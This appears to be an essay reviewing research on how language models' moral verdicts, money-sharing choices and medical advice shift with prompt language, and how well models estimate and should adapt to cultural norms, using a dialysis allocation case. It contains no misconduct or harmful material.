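Translation may alter the dilemma. For *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024), researchers used Google's translation software to present moral dilemmas in six languages, and reviewers suggested changing only one or two words in each. The researchers also checked the meaning by translating the results back into English. This can catch a changed fact, but it can miss a change of tone that makes one party sound more sympathetic.

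The instructions can also differ between languages. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested models on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Its Arabic and Chinese prompts worded the player's objective differently from the others, so the paper doesn't attribute the differences in results to language alone.

A model may also reason less well in a language that made up little of its training text. *Cross-Linguistic Moral Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work in which models scored lower on a test of moral reasoning in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Chinese or Spanish. A model that gives an unusual verdict in Swahili may therefore have misread the case rather than weighed the claims differently.

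Language can also suggest where the people in a case live. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described one patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The patient was 38 and had had a headache for two weeks, with blurred vision and morning nausea. The model rated the case about equally severe in every language (7.7 to 8.0 out of 10), but its advice differed. Wong then added a sentence placing the patient in the United States.

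| Language | Sent to the emergency room, no location given | Sent to the emergency room, patient in the US |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

Poor translation doesn't seem to explain the gap between English and Japanese. Gemini recommended the emergency room in 37% of runs when it translated the Japanese prompt into English before assessing it. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo cut the rate from 30% to 7%. Wong concludes that the model infers the country from the language and applies that country's medical customs, such as visiting a clinic first in Japan.

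Language can't matter only as a clue to location. If it did, stating the location should have brought the six languages together, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 30 percentage points to 57. The experiment covered only one case and one model. Still, the Tokyo result suggests a risk for allocation studies. A model given a Japanese prompt about two kidney patients may answer as if Japanese transplant rules applied, even though the prompt never mentions them.

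Even when a model's answers vary with the language, they may not reflect the views of the people who speak it. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's civic and moral judgments in several languages with two large surveys of values. The judgments varied, but they did not preserve the moral differences between countries that the surveys recorded.

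### Trolley problems in more than 100 languages

The comparison covering the most languages grew out of the Moral Machine's self-driving-car dilemmas, which drew more than 40 million human judgments from over 200 countries and territories. For *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues translated dilemmas of this kind into more than 100 languages and put them to 19 models. The dilemmas, collected as MultiTP, vary the victims' species, gender, fitness, social status, age and number. The human answers were sorted by country, so the researchers matched them to languages using data on where each language's speakers live.

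The models matched people significantly more closely in some languages than in others. An early version, *Multilingual Trolley Problems for Language Models*, lists English and Korean among the languages with the closest match. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so MultiTP is now more useful as a set of questions than as evidence about current systems.

Its main measure is also easy to misread. If a model spares the young in every language, but speakers of one language favour the young much more strongly than speakers of another, the model will match the first group better even though its verdicts are the same in both languages. To find out whether language changes a model's verdicts, a researcher has to compare its verdicts across languages.

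*Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024) found that the judgments of GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B depended on the prompt's language. But when a researcher switches a prompt from English to Chinese, the model usually reasons in Chinese too, and the language of either the prompt or the reasoning could affect the verdict.

### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

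Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the language of the dilemma and the language the model reasoned in separately. They collected 847 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used, and adapted 1,048 from a Chinese collection of moral questions. Thirteen models judged whether the narrator of each story had acted wrongly. A verdict of wrongdoing counted as harsh.

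All 13 models judged the stories both entirely in English and entirely in Chinese. Nine also judged English stories while reasoning in Chinese, and Chinese stories while reasoning in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini could not be tested this way because they did not reason in Chinese when told to, and the other two models did not produce separate reasoning.

Let Y(*s*, *r*) be the percentage of harsh verdicts when the story is in language *s* and the reasoning in language *r*. The two effects are:

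Input effect = ½ × ( |Y(CN, EN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(EN, CN)| )

Reasoning effect = ½ × ( |Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)| )

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction. Some invented percentages show how the formulas work.

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 44% | 36% |
| Chinese story | 42% | 32% |

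Translating the story into Chinese lowers the rate by 2 points when the model reasons in English and by 4 when it reasons in Chinese, so the average input effect is 3 points. Switching the reasoning to Chinese lowers the rate by 8 points for English stories and 10 for Chinese ones, so the average reasoning effect is 9 points. A researcher who tested only the all-English and all-Chinese versions would find a 12-point drop but could not tell how much of it came from each change.

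Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.2 points and an average input effect of 3.5 for the Reddit stories, compared with 6.9 and 3.3 for the Chinese-origin stories. On average, reasoning in Chinese made verdicts more lenient. The models varied widely. Changing the reasoning language shifted the verdicts of Baidu's Ernie 4.5 by more than 20 points but barely changed those of Claude Sonnet 4.

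The exact sizes of these effects are doubtful. Applying the formulas to the paper's percentages for each model gives a reasoning effect of 11.3 points and an input effect of 7.2 for the Reddit stories, and 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese-origin ones. Some of the published numbers must be wrong, because Grok 4's rate of harsh verdicts reportedly changed by 19 points between two conditions in which only 12% of its verdicts differed. The reasoning effect is larger than the input effect in both the published and recalculated figures, so that conclusion is safer than the claim that it is twice as large.

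#### Whether the reasoning language is really responsible

Li and colleagues checked several other explanations, including the choice of translator. They had asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the Reddit stories into natural, colloquial Chinese, and the translations sometimes changed the setting, such as by turning YouTube clips into videos on the Chinese app Xiaohongshu. When they repeated the experiment on eight models with Google's more literal translations, the reasoning effect was 7.8 points and the input effect was 3.4, so the choice of translator doesn't explain the pattern.

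Some models also didn't follow the instruction to reason in English. In the six that nearly always followed it, the effects were closer together, at 5.2 and 3.5 points. Ernie never followed it for the Chinese-origin stories, yet its listed rate of harsh verdicts was 43.6% when told to reason in English and 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. If Ernie reasoned in Chinese throughout, the language of its reasoning can't have caused that difference, but the instruction may have, because it also told the model that it was a native speaker of English or Chinese. The apparent effect of language could therefore come partly from playing a character.

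To test this, the researchers gave three models 30 stories and told them to answer in Chinese but apply the same ethical principles as in English. This removed between 12% and 33% of the changes in verdict, depending on the model. The result is only suggestive because there were so few stories, but it gives little support to the idea that a developer can solve the problem by adding one sentence of instruction.

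The amount of reasoning may also affect the verdicts. The models' reasoning in Chinese had about a quarter as many characters as their reasoning in English. Chinese needs fewer characters to express the same thought, but the models may also have deliberated less. Shorter explanations tended to accompany lenient verdicts.

One of the Reddit stories shows how a model can apply a society's customs when judging in its language. The narrator and their partner take in the narrator's sister and her husband, who have lost their home to medical debts, and then object when the guests shower together. Judging in English, a model blamed the narrator for imposing a needless restriction on people under great stress. In Chinese, it sided with the narrator, partly because shared bathing "can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture." Nothing in the original story places the family in China, so even if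 models should adapt to a society's customs, this one had little reason to apply Chinese ones.

Li and colleagues also examined which moral considerations, such as harm or loyalty, were associated with harsh verdicts. The considerations ranked similarly in importance across the language conditions, with an average correlation of 0.88, so they conclude that the models keep the same priorities but apply them more leniently in Chinese. That may be reassuring for allocation, because a choice between two kidney patients has no lenient option, so a general shift towards leniency might not change it. Stories about blame can't show whether this is true.

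### Matching people who speak the language

If models adopted the morality of a language's speakers when prompted in that language, Hindi prompts should bring their verdicts closer to those of Hindi speakers. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They used four sets of dilemmas. Two had judgments that originated in English, one had judgments from Chinese annotators, and UniMoral had judgments collected separately in each of the six languages.

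They scored the models with weighted F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of how common each answer is. "Accurate" here means only that the model gave the answer most annotators had given. On UniMoral, the scores were:

| Prompt and human judgments in | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
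| Hindi | 0.32 |

English also came first on the English-origin dilemmas, as one would expect. On the Chinese-origin set, English still scored slightly higher than Chinese, but both did poorly. The best score in any language on that set was 0.51, in Russian.

The UniMoral results are stronger evidence because the advantage for English can't come from translating English judgments. Farid and colleagues see a systematic effect of language on the models' behaviour. The models may have understood the Hindi dilemmas badly, or understood them and judged them differently from Hindi speakers. Both are plausible, and the scores can't be used to tell which happened. Qwen 3.5 27B, the best model overall, wrote shorter reasoning in Hindi and appealed to duties more often than to consequences, whereas in the other five languages it appealed mostly to consequences.

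The annotators may also have disagreed more in some languages than in others. If 52% of them choose one answer, a model that chooses the other is marked wrong even though almost half of them agree with it. The models had at most 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so larger commercial models might have a smaller gap. But if a clinic used a small open model to advise Hindi speakers, a good English score would be poor evidence that the advice matched its patients' views.

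### How the same answers can show a large or small effect

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* studied nine languages, from Danish to Bengali, and seems to contradict all this. In its first experiment, six models gave 48,128 ratings of how acceptable various actions were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some scenarios involved corruption or tax evasion, and others everyday matters such as lying to a friend or dividing something fairly. Language explained less than 0.2% of the variance in the ratings.

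That figure is η² (eta squared), the variation between the languages' average ratings divided by the variation among all the ratings. Here it was 0.0015. If the ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the language averages would typically be about 0.04 points (√0.0015) from the overall average. The difference was still highly statistically significant, because with 48,128 ratings even a tiny difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

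But an average over all scenarios can hide differences between languages in individual scenarios. A model might be more permissive in Hindi about one action and stricter about another, leaving its overall Hindi average unchanged. When the same study compared languages one scenario at a time, the standard deviation of their average ratings was typically about 0.2 points. This is still modest on a five-point scale, but about five times the 0.04 in the example above.

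Li and colleagues' results depend even more on the measure. Their main figures show the shift in the overall percentage of harsh verdicts, but they also recorded how often individual verdicts changed. By that second measure, the reasoning language no longer has a larger effect than the input language. On average across the nine models, changing either one altered about 18% of verdicts on the Reddit stories. On the Chinese-origin stories, changing the input language altered 16% of verdicts, and changing the reasoning language altered 13%.

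An invented set of 100 dilemmas shows how both results can be true.

| What changes | Harsh to lenient | Lenient to harsh | Verdicts changed | Fall in harsh verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input language | 10 | 8 | 18% | 2 points |
| Reasoning language | 13 | 5 | 18% | 8 points |

Changing the input language moves verdicts in both directions, and most of the changes cancel out. The last column shows whether a model is generally harsher in English, which would matter to a regulator. A patient would care about the number of changed verdicts, because it shows whether the language of the consultation could change who gets the kidney.

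Some of those verdicts would have changed even if the stories had only been reworded in English. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that trivial edits in English changed 7.5% of verdicts, and a translation is at least as large an edit. Comparing each translated story with a reworded English one would show how many changes are due to language. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations between utilities in seven languages, but these can't show how many verdicts changed.

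The choice of dilemmas also affects the result. In the second experiment of the nine-language study, some scenarios hinted that an institution was working badly without saying whether it had failed. The models' ratings differed more between languages in these scenarios than in everyday ones. When a prompt leaves out facts, a model may infer more from the language, as Gemini seems to have done with the patient's location. However, the planned comparison was between these scenarios and versions that stated the failure outright, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The spread between languages also ranged from 0.04 to 0.34 points across the ambiguous scenarios, so the result of a study with only a few of them could depend heavily on which ones it used.

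### Dividing and bargaining over money

Very few studies have given a model the same scarce-resource problem in several languages, and the kidney and housing experiments did not compare languages. The closest evidence comes from games about money.

*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had models play the ultimatum game in English, Gujarati, Hindi and Punjabi. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Under the stated rules, a rejection leaves both with nothing. Four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, played one another in every pairing, for 360 games per language.

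| Language | Proposals accepted | Average first offer | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 43.3 | 62.1 | 36.3 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 | 58.6 | 35.3 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 | 59.4 | 37.0 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 | 63.3 | 33.4 |

Acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, and first offers were significantly lower in Punjabi than in any other language. The responder's final payoff did not differ significantly between languages. The payoffs are hard to reconcile with the rules. If about 16% of the Gujarati games had left both players with nothing, the two average payoffs could total at most about 84 units out of 100, but they total 94. The lower Punjabi offers are better evidence of a language effect than the lower acceptance rates, because they don't depend on how the researchers counted rejections.

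The experiment mainly varied the language the models spoke. Their instructions were in English. Models assigned an Indian language were told to "speak and bargain only in" that language, while models playing in English got no such instruction. Sinha and colleagues tried three other wordings, including one with this instruction in the Indian language itself, and found broadly the same pattern. This makes it less likely that a quirk of wording caused the result, but the models may still have been role-playing, since every version told them to be a certain kind of negotiator.

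A game about contributing to a shared pot gave broadly similar results. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three older models at first cooperated in roughly 40% to 60% of cases, but cooperation often collapsed faster in Vietnamese than in English. Each setting had only six to ten runs.

*Cross-Linguistic Moral Preferences in Large Language Models* contains the closest match to an allocation dilemma. In English and in Korean, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose between two ways of dividing money. The model was one of the two recipients, so these choices also tested selfishness. It faced six choices 100 times in each language. In five of them, how often it picked each option differed significantly between the languages, by 9 to 56 percentage points.

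In the most extreme case, the model could take $700 and leave the other person $200, or choose $600 for each of them. It took the $700 in 36% of the English runs and 92% of the Korean ones. But it also raised the other person's share from $400 to $750 more often in Korean when doing so cost it nothing, so Korean did not simply make it more selfish. Translation errors could have contributed to either result, because only Gemini itself checked the Korean versions.

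The researchers then gave the model professional personas, such as an economist or a lawyer, and the average gap between the languages fell from 25 points to 9. In the choice between $700 and an equal split, the gap narrowed mainly because the English answers changed. The personas raised the share of English runs that took the $700 from 36% to about 84%, while the Korean share fell from 92% to about 77%. In both languages, the model now usually chose the unequal division, which only 27% of people had chosen in the original experiment. The paper's figures therefore show an overall move away from equality, although it describes the change as a move towards it.

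## Whether models track and respect differences between societies

Gemini divided money differently in English and Korean, but people also divide it differently from one society to another. A model that gives the same answer everywhere will match some societies better than others, but adapting its answers requires information about how the societies differ.

### How people share money

Henrich (2000) reports that in the ultimatum game, people in industrial societies offer between 40% and 50% on average and often reject offers below 20%. A purely selfish responder would instead accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing.

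Nearly all of the early evidence came from university students, so Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, ran such games in 15 small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers. They also used the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. Pure self-interest did not explain behaviour in any of the 15 societies, which differed from one another much more than groups of students had.

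*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) lists some of the field results. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The Machiguenga of Peru offered only about a quarter of the money, yet responders rejected one offer out of 21 (4.8%). The Aché of Paraguay most often offered half and rejected no offers. The Hadza of Tanzania rejected 24% of offers.

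Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from cooperating in daily life. A society one standard deviation higher on cooperation made average offers about 0.6 standard deviations higher. For market trade, the difference was about 0.4. Individual characteristics such as wealth did not consistently predict how people played. Play often resembled everyday habits. For example, Aché households share a hunter's meat equally, while the Machiguenga cooperate mainly within the family.

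A much larger experiment, reported in *Fairness Across the World* (2026), tested which inequalities people accept. Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen, Erik Sørensen and Bertil Tungodden had more than 65,000 people in 60 countries decide what two real workers should earn. One worker started with $6 and the other with nothing. Participants learned why, and could then leave the payments unchanged, move some of the money or make them equal.

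| Why one worker had the $6 | Possible payments | Average inequality chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | $6 and $0, $4.50 and $1.50, or $3 and $3 | 0.366 |
| Better performance | The same | 0.678 |
| Luck, and half of any money moved is lost | $6 and $0, $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 and $2 | 0.417 |

The last column gives a Gini coefficient from Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, where 0 means equal payments and 1 means one worker keeps everything. People accepted 85% more inequality when it reflected performance instead of luck, but only 14% more when sharing was wasteful.

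Norwegians chose the least inequality and Chinese participants the most, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, an interview with Tungodden. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that most people in China and India also opposed redistributing what others had gained by chance.

Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, describe three views of fairness with formulas. Suppose two workers produce *a*₁ and *a*₂ units, sell them at prices *p*₁ and *p*₂ that neither controls, and earn *X* between them. Worker 1's fair share is then:

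- Egalitarian: *X* ÷ 2
- Meritocratic: *X* × *a*₁ ÷ (*a*₁ + *a*₂)
- Libertarian: *X* × *a*₁*p*₁ ÷ (*a*₁*p*₁ + *a*₂*p*₂)

If Worker 1 makes 30 units that sell for $2 each and Worker 2 makes 10 that sell for $4 each, they earn $60 and $40. An egalitarian would split the $100 equally, giving Worker 1 $50. A meritocrat would give Worker 1 $75, because Worker 1 made three-quarters of the units and the prices were a matter of luck. A libertarian would leave Worker 1 with $60.

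Each participant saw only one version of the experiment, so the researchers had to estimate how common these views were by comparing groups. If 70% of a country's participants accept inequality due to performance and 30% accept inequality due to luck, the estimate is 30% egalitarians, 30% libertarians and 40% meritocrats, although the researchers can't tell which view each participant holds. Richer countries tended to have a larger share of meritocrats (the correlation with the logarithm of national income per person was 0.62). In an earlier comparison, the United States and Norway had similar shares of meritocrats. The main difference was that the United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians.

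People in different societies can make the same choice for different reasons. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) ran a similar experiment with students at elite universities in China and France. The Chinese students more often left the payments alone, even when the starting split was fairly equal. They may have been reluctant to interfere, which is different from thinking the split was fair. Tungodden also notes that people in some cultures don't believe in luck. A model could therefore reproduce the Chinese choices exactly and still misrepresent what people in China consider fair.

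### Knowing a norm, applying it and deciding whether to

An invented case shows how a model would need to use such information. A district clinic has one dialysis place available and two patients, aged 30 and 70. Both will die soon without dialysis, and either would gain five years from it. Most people in the district think the older patient should come first, because they believe the young owe care to their elders.

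A model that knows the norm can estimate how many people in the district would put the elder first. It applies the norm if it chooses as they would when the clinic asks it to. If the clinic just asks who should get the place, without mentioning local opinion, the model has to decide whether to apply the norm.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might describe the district's view accurately but still pick the younger patient when told to answer as a local person would. Or it might apply the norm correctly when asked, but then also apply it to a patient who rejects it.

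### Estimating norms in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested models' knowledge of norms directly. It used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 scenarios were, from −2.5 to +2.5. Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, with one of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were asked to estimate the average rating of each scenario in each society.

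For each scenario, the researchers calculated:

Compression = standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies ÷ standard deviation of the survey averages across societies

A value of 1 means the model's estimates vary between societies by the right amount, and a value below 1 means they vary too little. The researchers also calculated the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages. The two measures detect different mistakes, as invented ratings of an elders-first rule show.

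| | Society 1 | Society 2 | Society 3 | Society 4 | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | | |
| Model P | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model Q | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Model P ranks the societies correctly but halves the differences between them, so doubling the estimated differences would correct them. Model Q gets the size of the differences right but assigns them to the wrong societies, which rescaling can't fix.

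The real models made both mistakes. Their average compression ranged from 0.43 to 0.49, so they made societies look less than half as different as they were. The average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33, or 0.26 to 0.40 after correcting for noise in the survey and the models' answers.

The low correlations matter more than the compression. Someone who knows little about a society does best to guess close to the worldwide average. If estimates correlate with the truth at 0.3, the spread that minimises the squared errors is 0.3 times the real spread. The models' estimates already varied more than that, so telling a model to exaggerate cultural differences would probably make its estimates worse.

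Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. The models distinguished societies fairly well on kissing and flirting but poorly on talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which would give models more to learn from. None of the 150 scenarios was designed to test who should get a scarce resource, but if this explanation is right, models might know more about national arguments over organ donation than about unwritten expectations of who in a family eats first.

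The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for how unusual each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios. Prompting in the local language helped only modestly.

The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of participants were students. The makeup of the sample doesn't seem to explain the poor results, because asking GPT-5 specifically about university students and comparing its answers with the students' own raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

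Vicario and colleagues' comparison of multilingual answers with values surveys supports the same conclusion. Both studies concern averages, which are the easiest thing to learn about a society. A clinic would also need to know how much people disagreed and whether they would make exceptions.

### Imitating people from six societies

Luther and Brown found that naming a country can move a model's answers in the right direction. González Bonorino and colleagues built "synthetic cultural agents" by instructing models to answer as members of a particular society: the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimané, Aché, Orma or Yanomami.

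A program first searched the web for each group's characteristics and selected relevant passages. A model turned these into a profile covering topics such as kinship, values and economic life. GPT-3.5 then received the profile and responded as a representative member of the group. In each game, it answered yes or no to 11 possible divisions, from 0% to 100%, 100 times each. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave comparable results in this step.

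González Bonorino and colleagues conclude that the agents qualitatively resembled real people where data existed, but their figures for responders in the ultimatum game only weakly support this.

| Society | People: all offers rejected | Agent: offers of 10–30% rejected | Agent: equal splits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 24% | 77% | 17% |
| Machiguenga | 4.8% | 54% | 43% |
| Orma | 4% | 72% | 46% |
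| Tsimané | 0% | 68% | 41% |
| Aché | 0% | 73% | 39% |

Among these five, the Hadza agent rejected low offers most often, and Hadza people had also rejected the most offers. The Machiguenga agent rejected the fewest low offers, although Machiguenga people had rejected the second most offers. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because people mostly responded to whatever offers others chose to make. Equal splits give a fairer comparison for the Aché, whose most common offer was half. Aché people rejected no offers, but the Aché agent rejected equal splits 39% of the time.

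The results were worse in the dictator game, where the Tsimané agent agreed to only 46 of 1,100 proposed divisions and the Yanomami agent to four. A dictator has to divide the money, so an agent that rejects nearly every division hasn't shown how it would share it. González Bonorino and colleagues describe the Yanomami agent as the closest to pure self-interest, but it agreed to keep all the money in only one of 100 attempts, when a selfish player would have agreed every time.

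Even a close match would not have shown that the model understood these societies. Researchers had published the field results long before OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, and a web search about the Hadza could turn up summaries. The model could have recalled that the Hadza reject low offers without connecting this to how they live.

González Bonorino and colleagues compared their agents only with published results and did not test whether the model was recalling those results. They recognise that it would be better to profile a group that nobody has studied, run the agent, and only then play the games with people. Their Yanomami agent rejected 91% of low offers, which is one such prediction because the researchers knew of no experiments with Yanomami people.

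Another test would change only the group's name in a profile, or only the facts about its economy. Answers that changed with the name would suggest recall, while answers that changed with the facts would suggest that the model was using the description. The agents' current results are poor evidence of either. A model that accurately recalled the fieldwork would have had the Aché agent accept half.

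The researchers suggest that the high rejection rates might reflect changes in these societies as they became more involved in markets. This is possible, but without new fieldwork to confirm it, the same explanation could excuse almost any mismatch. The researchers also present the agents as a cheap way to try out experiments before visiting a community. The agents may be useful for finding confusing instructions, but they can't replace asking the community how it would divide a scarce resource.

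### What models choose when nobody names a society

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the ones the same model gave for the United States, and for the other model the United States came second. The ratings matched Americans' actual survey answers less closely, with the United States ranking between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies surveyed.

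*CCD-Bench* tested which cultural region's advice models prefer when they can choose among several. Hasibur Rahman and Hanan Salam had OpenAI's o3 write ten one-sentence answers to each of a set of open-ended questions about family, work, education and other subjects. There was one answer for each of ten cultural regions, based on the region's scores in GLOBE, a study of leadership and organisations in 62 societies. The answers did not name the regions. Each of the 17 models picked one answer to each of the 2,182 questions and explained its choice.

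| Region behind the answer | Share of choices (10% expected by chance) |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| Anglo | 11.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

Every model chose the Nordic answer most often, with shares from 16.1% for Cohere's command-r to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The Nordic answer was also the most common in all seven subject areas, and its share was highest in family dilemmas, at 23.9%. Models from the same developer tended to make similar choices, while the developer's home country made little difference.

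Rahman and Salam call the preferences Western-centric. The top two regions fit that description, but the sub-Saharan African answer did slightly better than the Anglo one, and one European region came last. A preference for cooperative, non-hierarchical advice would explain the ranking at least as well as a preference for the West.

The ten answers may not represent the regions well, because o3 wrote them from numerical scores and only one person checked them. That person had to judge what would seem reasonable in ten regions covering 62 societies. If o3 wrote more appealing sentences for the Nordic profile, the other models may have preferred the better writing. Rahman and Salam also did not ask people from the ten regions to choose among the answers. If people in Cairo and Warsaw also liked the Nordic answer best, the models' choices would look much less foreign to them.

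Picking each region's answer 10% of the time wouldn't show respect for different cultures either, since a model that chose at random would do the same. A better result would be a model that changed its choice when the question included a reason to, but *CCD-Bench* did not vary whether its questions included such a reason. It also used only English prompts and left out specialised reasoning models. Few of its dilemmas concern scarcity. One of the closest is about how a family should share responsibilities, where the answer might favour merit, age or equality between the sexes.

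The models rarely cited assertiveness or gender equality as reasons, mentioning them in 5.2% and 5.7% of explanations respectively. The abstract puts both below 3%, but those figures are each value's share of all the mentions in explanations that combine several values, not the share of explanations that mention it.

### Whether a model should adapt

People who agree about what models know can still disagree about what the model should tell the district clinic.

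One reason to follow the district's rule is that deciding who gets priority is a value judgment. A default that favours the young is also a value judgment, and it comes from a developer's training, not from anyone in the district. Local people have a serious reason for their rule. Where old people depend on their children instead of a pension, a duty to put elders first may help hold families together. Persad and colleagues' point about legitimacy also supports the district's rule, because residents have to accept the clinic's decisions as fair. People object when foreign officials overrule local residents, and the same objection applies to using a foreign company's model to overrule them.

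But by the same argument, the model would have to follow a majority that put men ahead of women, or one ethnic group ahead of another. Defenders of a minimum set of rights for everyone hold that some claims don't depend on local approval. The people a custom harms often have the least power to change it, so their silence in a survey is poor evidence of consent. The Seattle committee also followed local values when it favoured church-goers. A minimum set of rights can still leave much to local choice, perhaps including whether family duty should count.

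It is harder to say whether an elders-first rule falls below the floor. Persad and colleagues' argument supports priority for the young here, since the 70-year-old has already had a turn at being favoured. An elders-first rule lacks this defence, because a person who dies at 30 never reaches the age at which it would help. A supporter of the district could reply that fairness doesn't require giving everyone an equal number of years, and that honouring parents doesn't treat the young as inferior. Whoever sets the floor therefore has to make another value judgment, which people in different societies may also disagree about.

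A model that adapts to a society can also stereotype the people in it. The 70-year-old may want the younger patient to have the place, and the doctor asking the question may reject the local rule. *Fair or Unfair?*, from the Norwegian School of Economics, describes an experiment in which adults decided whether to equalise the pay of two children who had done the same task. In Norway, 62% made the payments fully equal, compared with 19% in Shanghai. Despite this large difference, if one adult is drawn at random from each place, there is a 43% chance that both equalised the payments fully or neither did. A model that assumed every user in Shanghai accepts unequal pay would be wrong about nearly one in five. Henrich and colleagues could not predict how individuals would play economic games from their wealth and similar facts, which suggests that giving the model a few personal details wouldn't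 reliably fix this.

A defender of adaptation can answer that every rule disappoints someone. The clinic has only one place, and a rule that most people accept seems better than one that few accept. Ignoring averages would also leave the model using its default, which is an average of somebody's views too.

That answer assumes the society has a shared view to follow. Almås and colleagues report that richer people within a country tend to be more meritocratic than poorer people, and that Norwegian 15-year-olds from poorer, less educated families are more often egalitarian. A model that adopted "the Norwegian view" would therefore take one side of a disagreement among Norwegians. In the district, the young may oppose the elders-first rule while their parents support it, and the people whose opinions reach the internet may belong mostly to one group. Someone who takes this disagreement seriously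 would want the model to describe it and leave the choice to the clinic.

Societies settle such disagreements through laws, votes and professional rules, and there is more reason to follow these than a survey average. If the clinic's board has openly adopted an elders-first rule after hearing objections, a model that applies it is helping a local institution carry out its own decision. The case for a floor still applies, so the model should not help with every rule, but there is much less reason to worry that it is guessing at people's values.

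When nobody has stated a rule, the model has to guess one from a place name or the language of the prompt, and current models guess badly. A correlation of 0.3 means their estimates account for only about 9% of the variation between societies. So even someone who thinks models should follow local principles has good reason not to want current models to do so unasked. A model could instead ask whether the clinic has a rule, or explain that the answer depends on whether age or family duty should count.

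A researcher could test this by giving a model the clinic's case in four versions: with no location, with the district named in passing, with the board's elders-first rule stated, and with a rule that puts men first. If the verdict changed when the district was named, that would suggest that the model relies on assumptions about local values. If the model applied the elders-first rule but objected to the men-first rule, that would suggest that it follows local principles within limits. If it treated both rules alike, that would mean either that it applies any local rule or that it doesn't adapt at all.

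## Grading the reasons and not only the verdict

Two models could both give a district clinic's dialysis place to the older patient, one because the board had adopted an elders-first rule and the other because the prompt listed that patient first. The second model might choose differently if the prompt listed the other patient first. Researchers have therefore begun to grade the reasons that models give as well as their verdicts.

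### Performance and competence

In February 2026, *Nature* published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Haas, Bridgers and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at the university where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, the paper argues that existing tests can show moral performance but not moral competence, because they check a model's answers and not what those answers are based on.

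There is plenty of evidence that models perform well on moral questions. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), people rated a model's moral explanations above those written by humans, especially when the wrongdoing directly harmed someone. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that a good current model will almost always answer a moral question more sensibly than most people would. May doesn't deny that the answers sound good, but he objects that talk of "moral expertise" assumes an ability nobody can yet test for.

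One obstacle is that models are trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a good answer may just repeat what philosophers have written. The *Nature* team proposes adversarial questions that are new to the model and designed to detect answers fitted to what the user seems to want to hear. One example is a case of artificial insemination that creates a very unusual family relationship.

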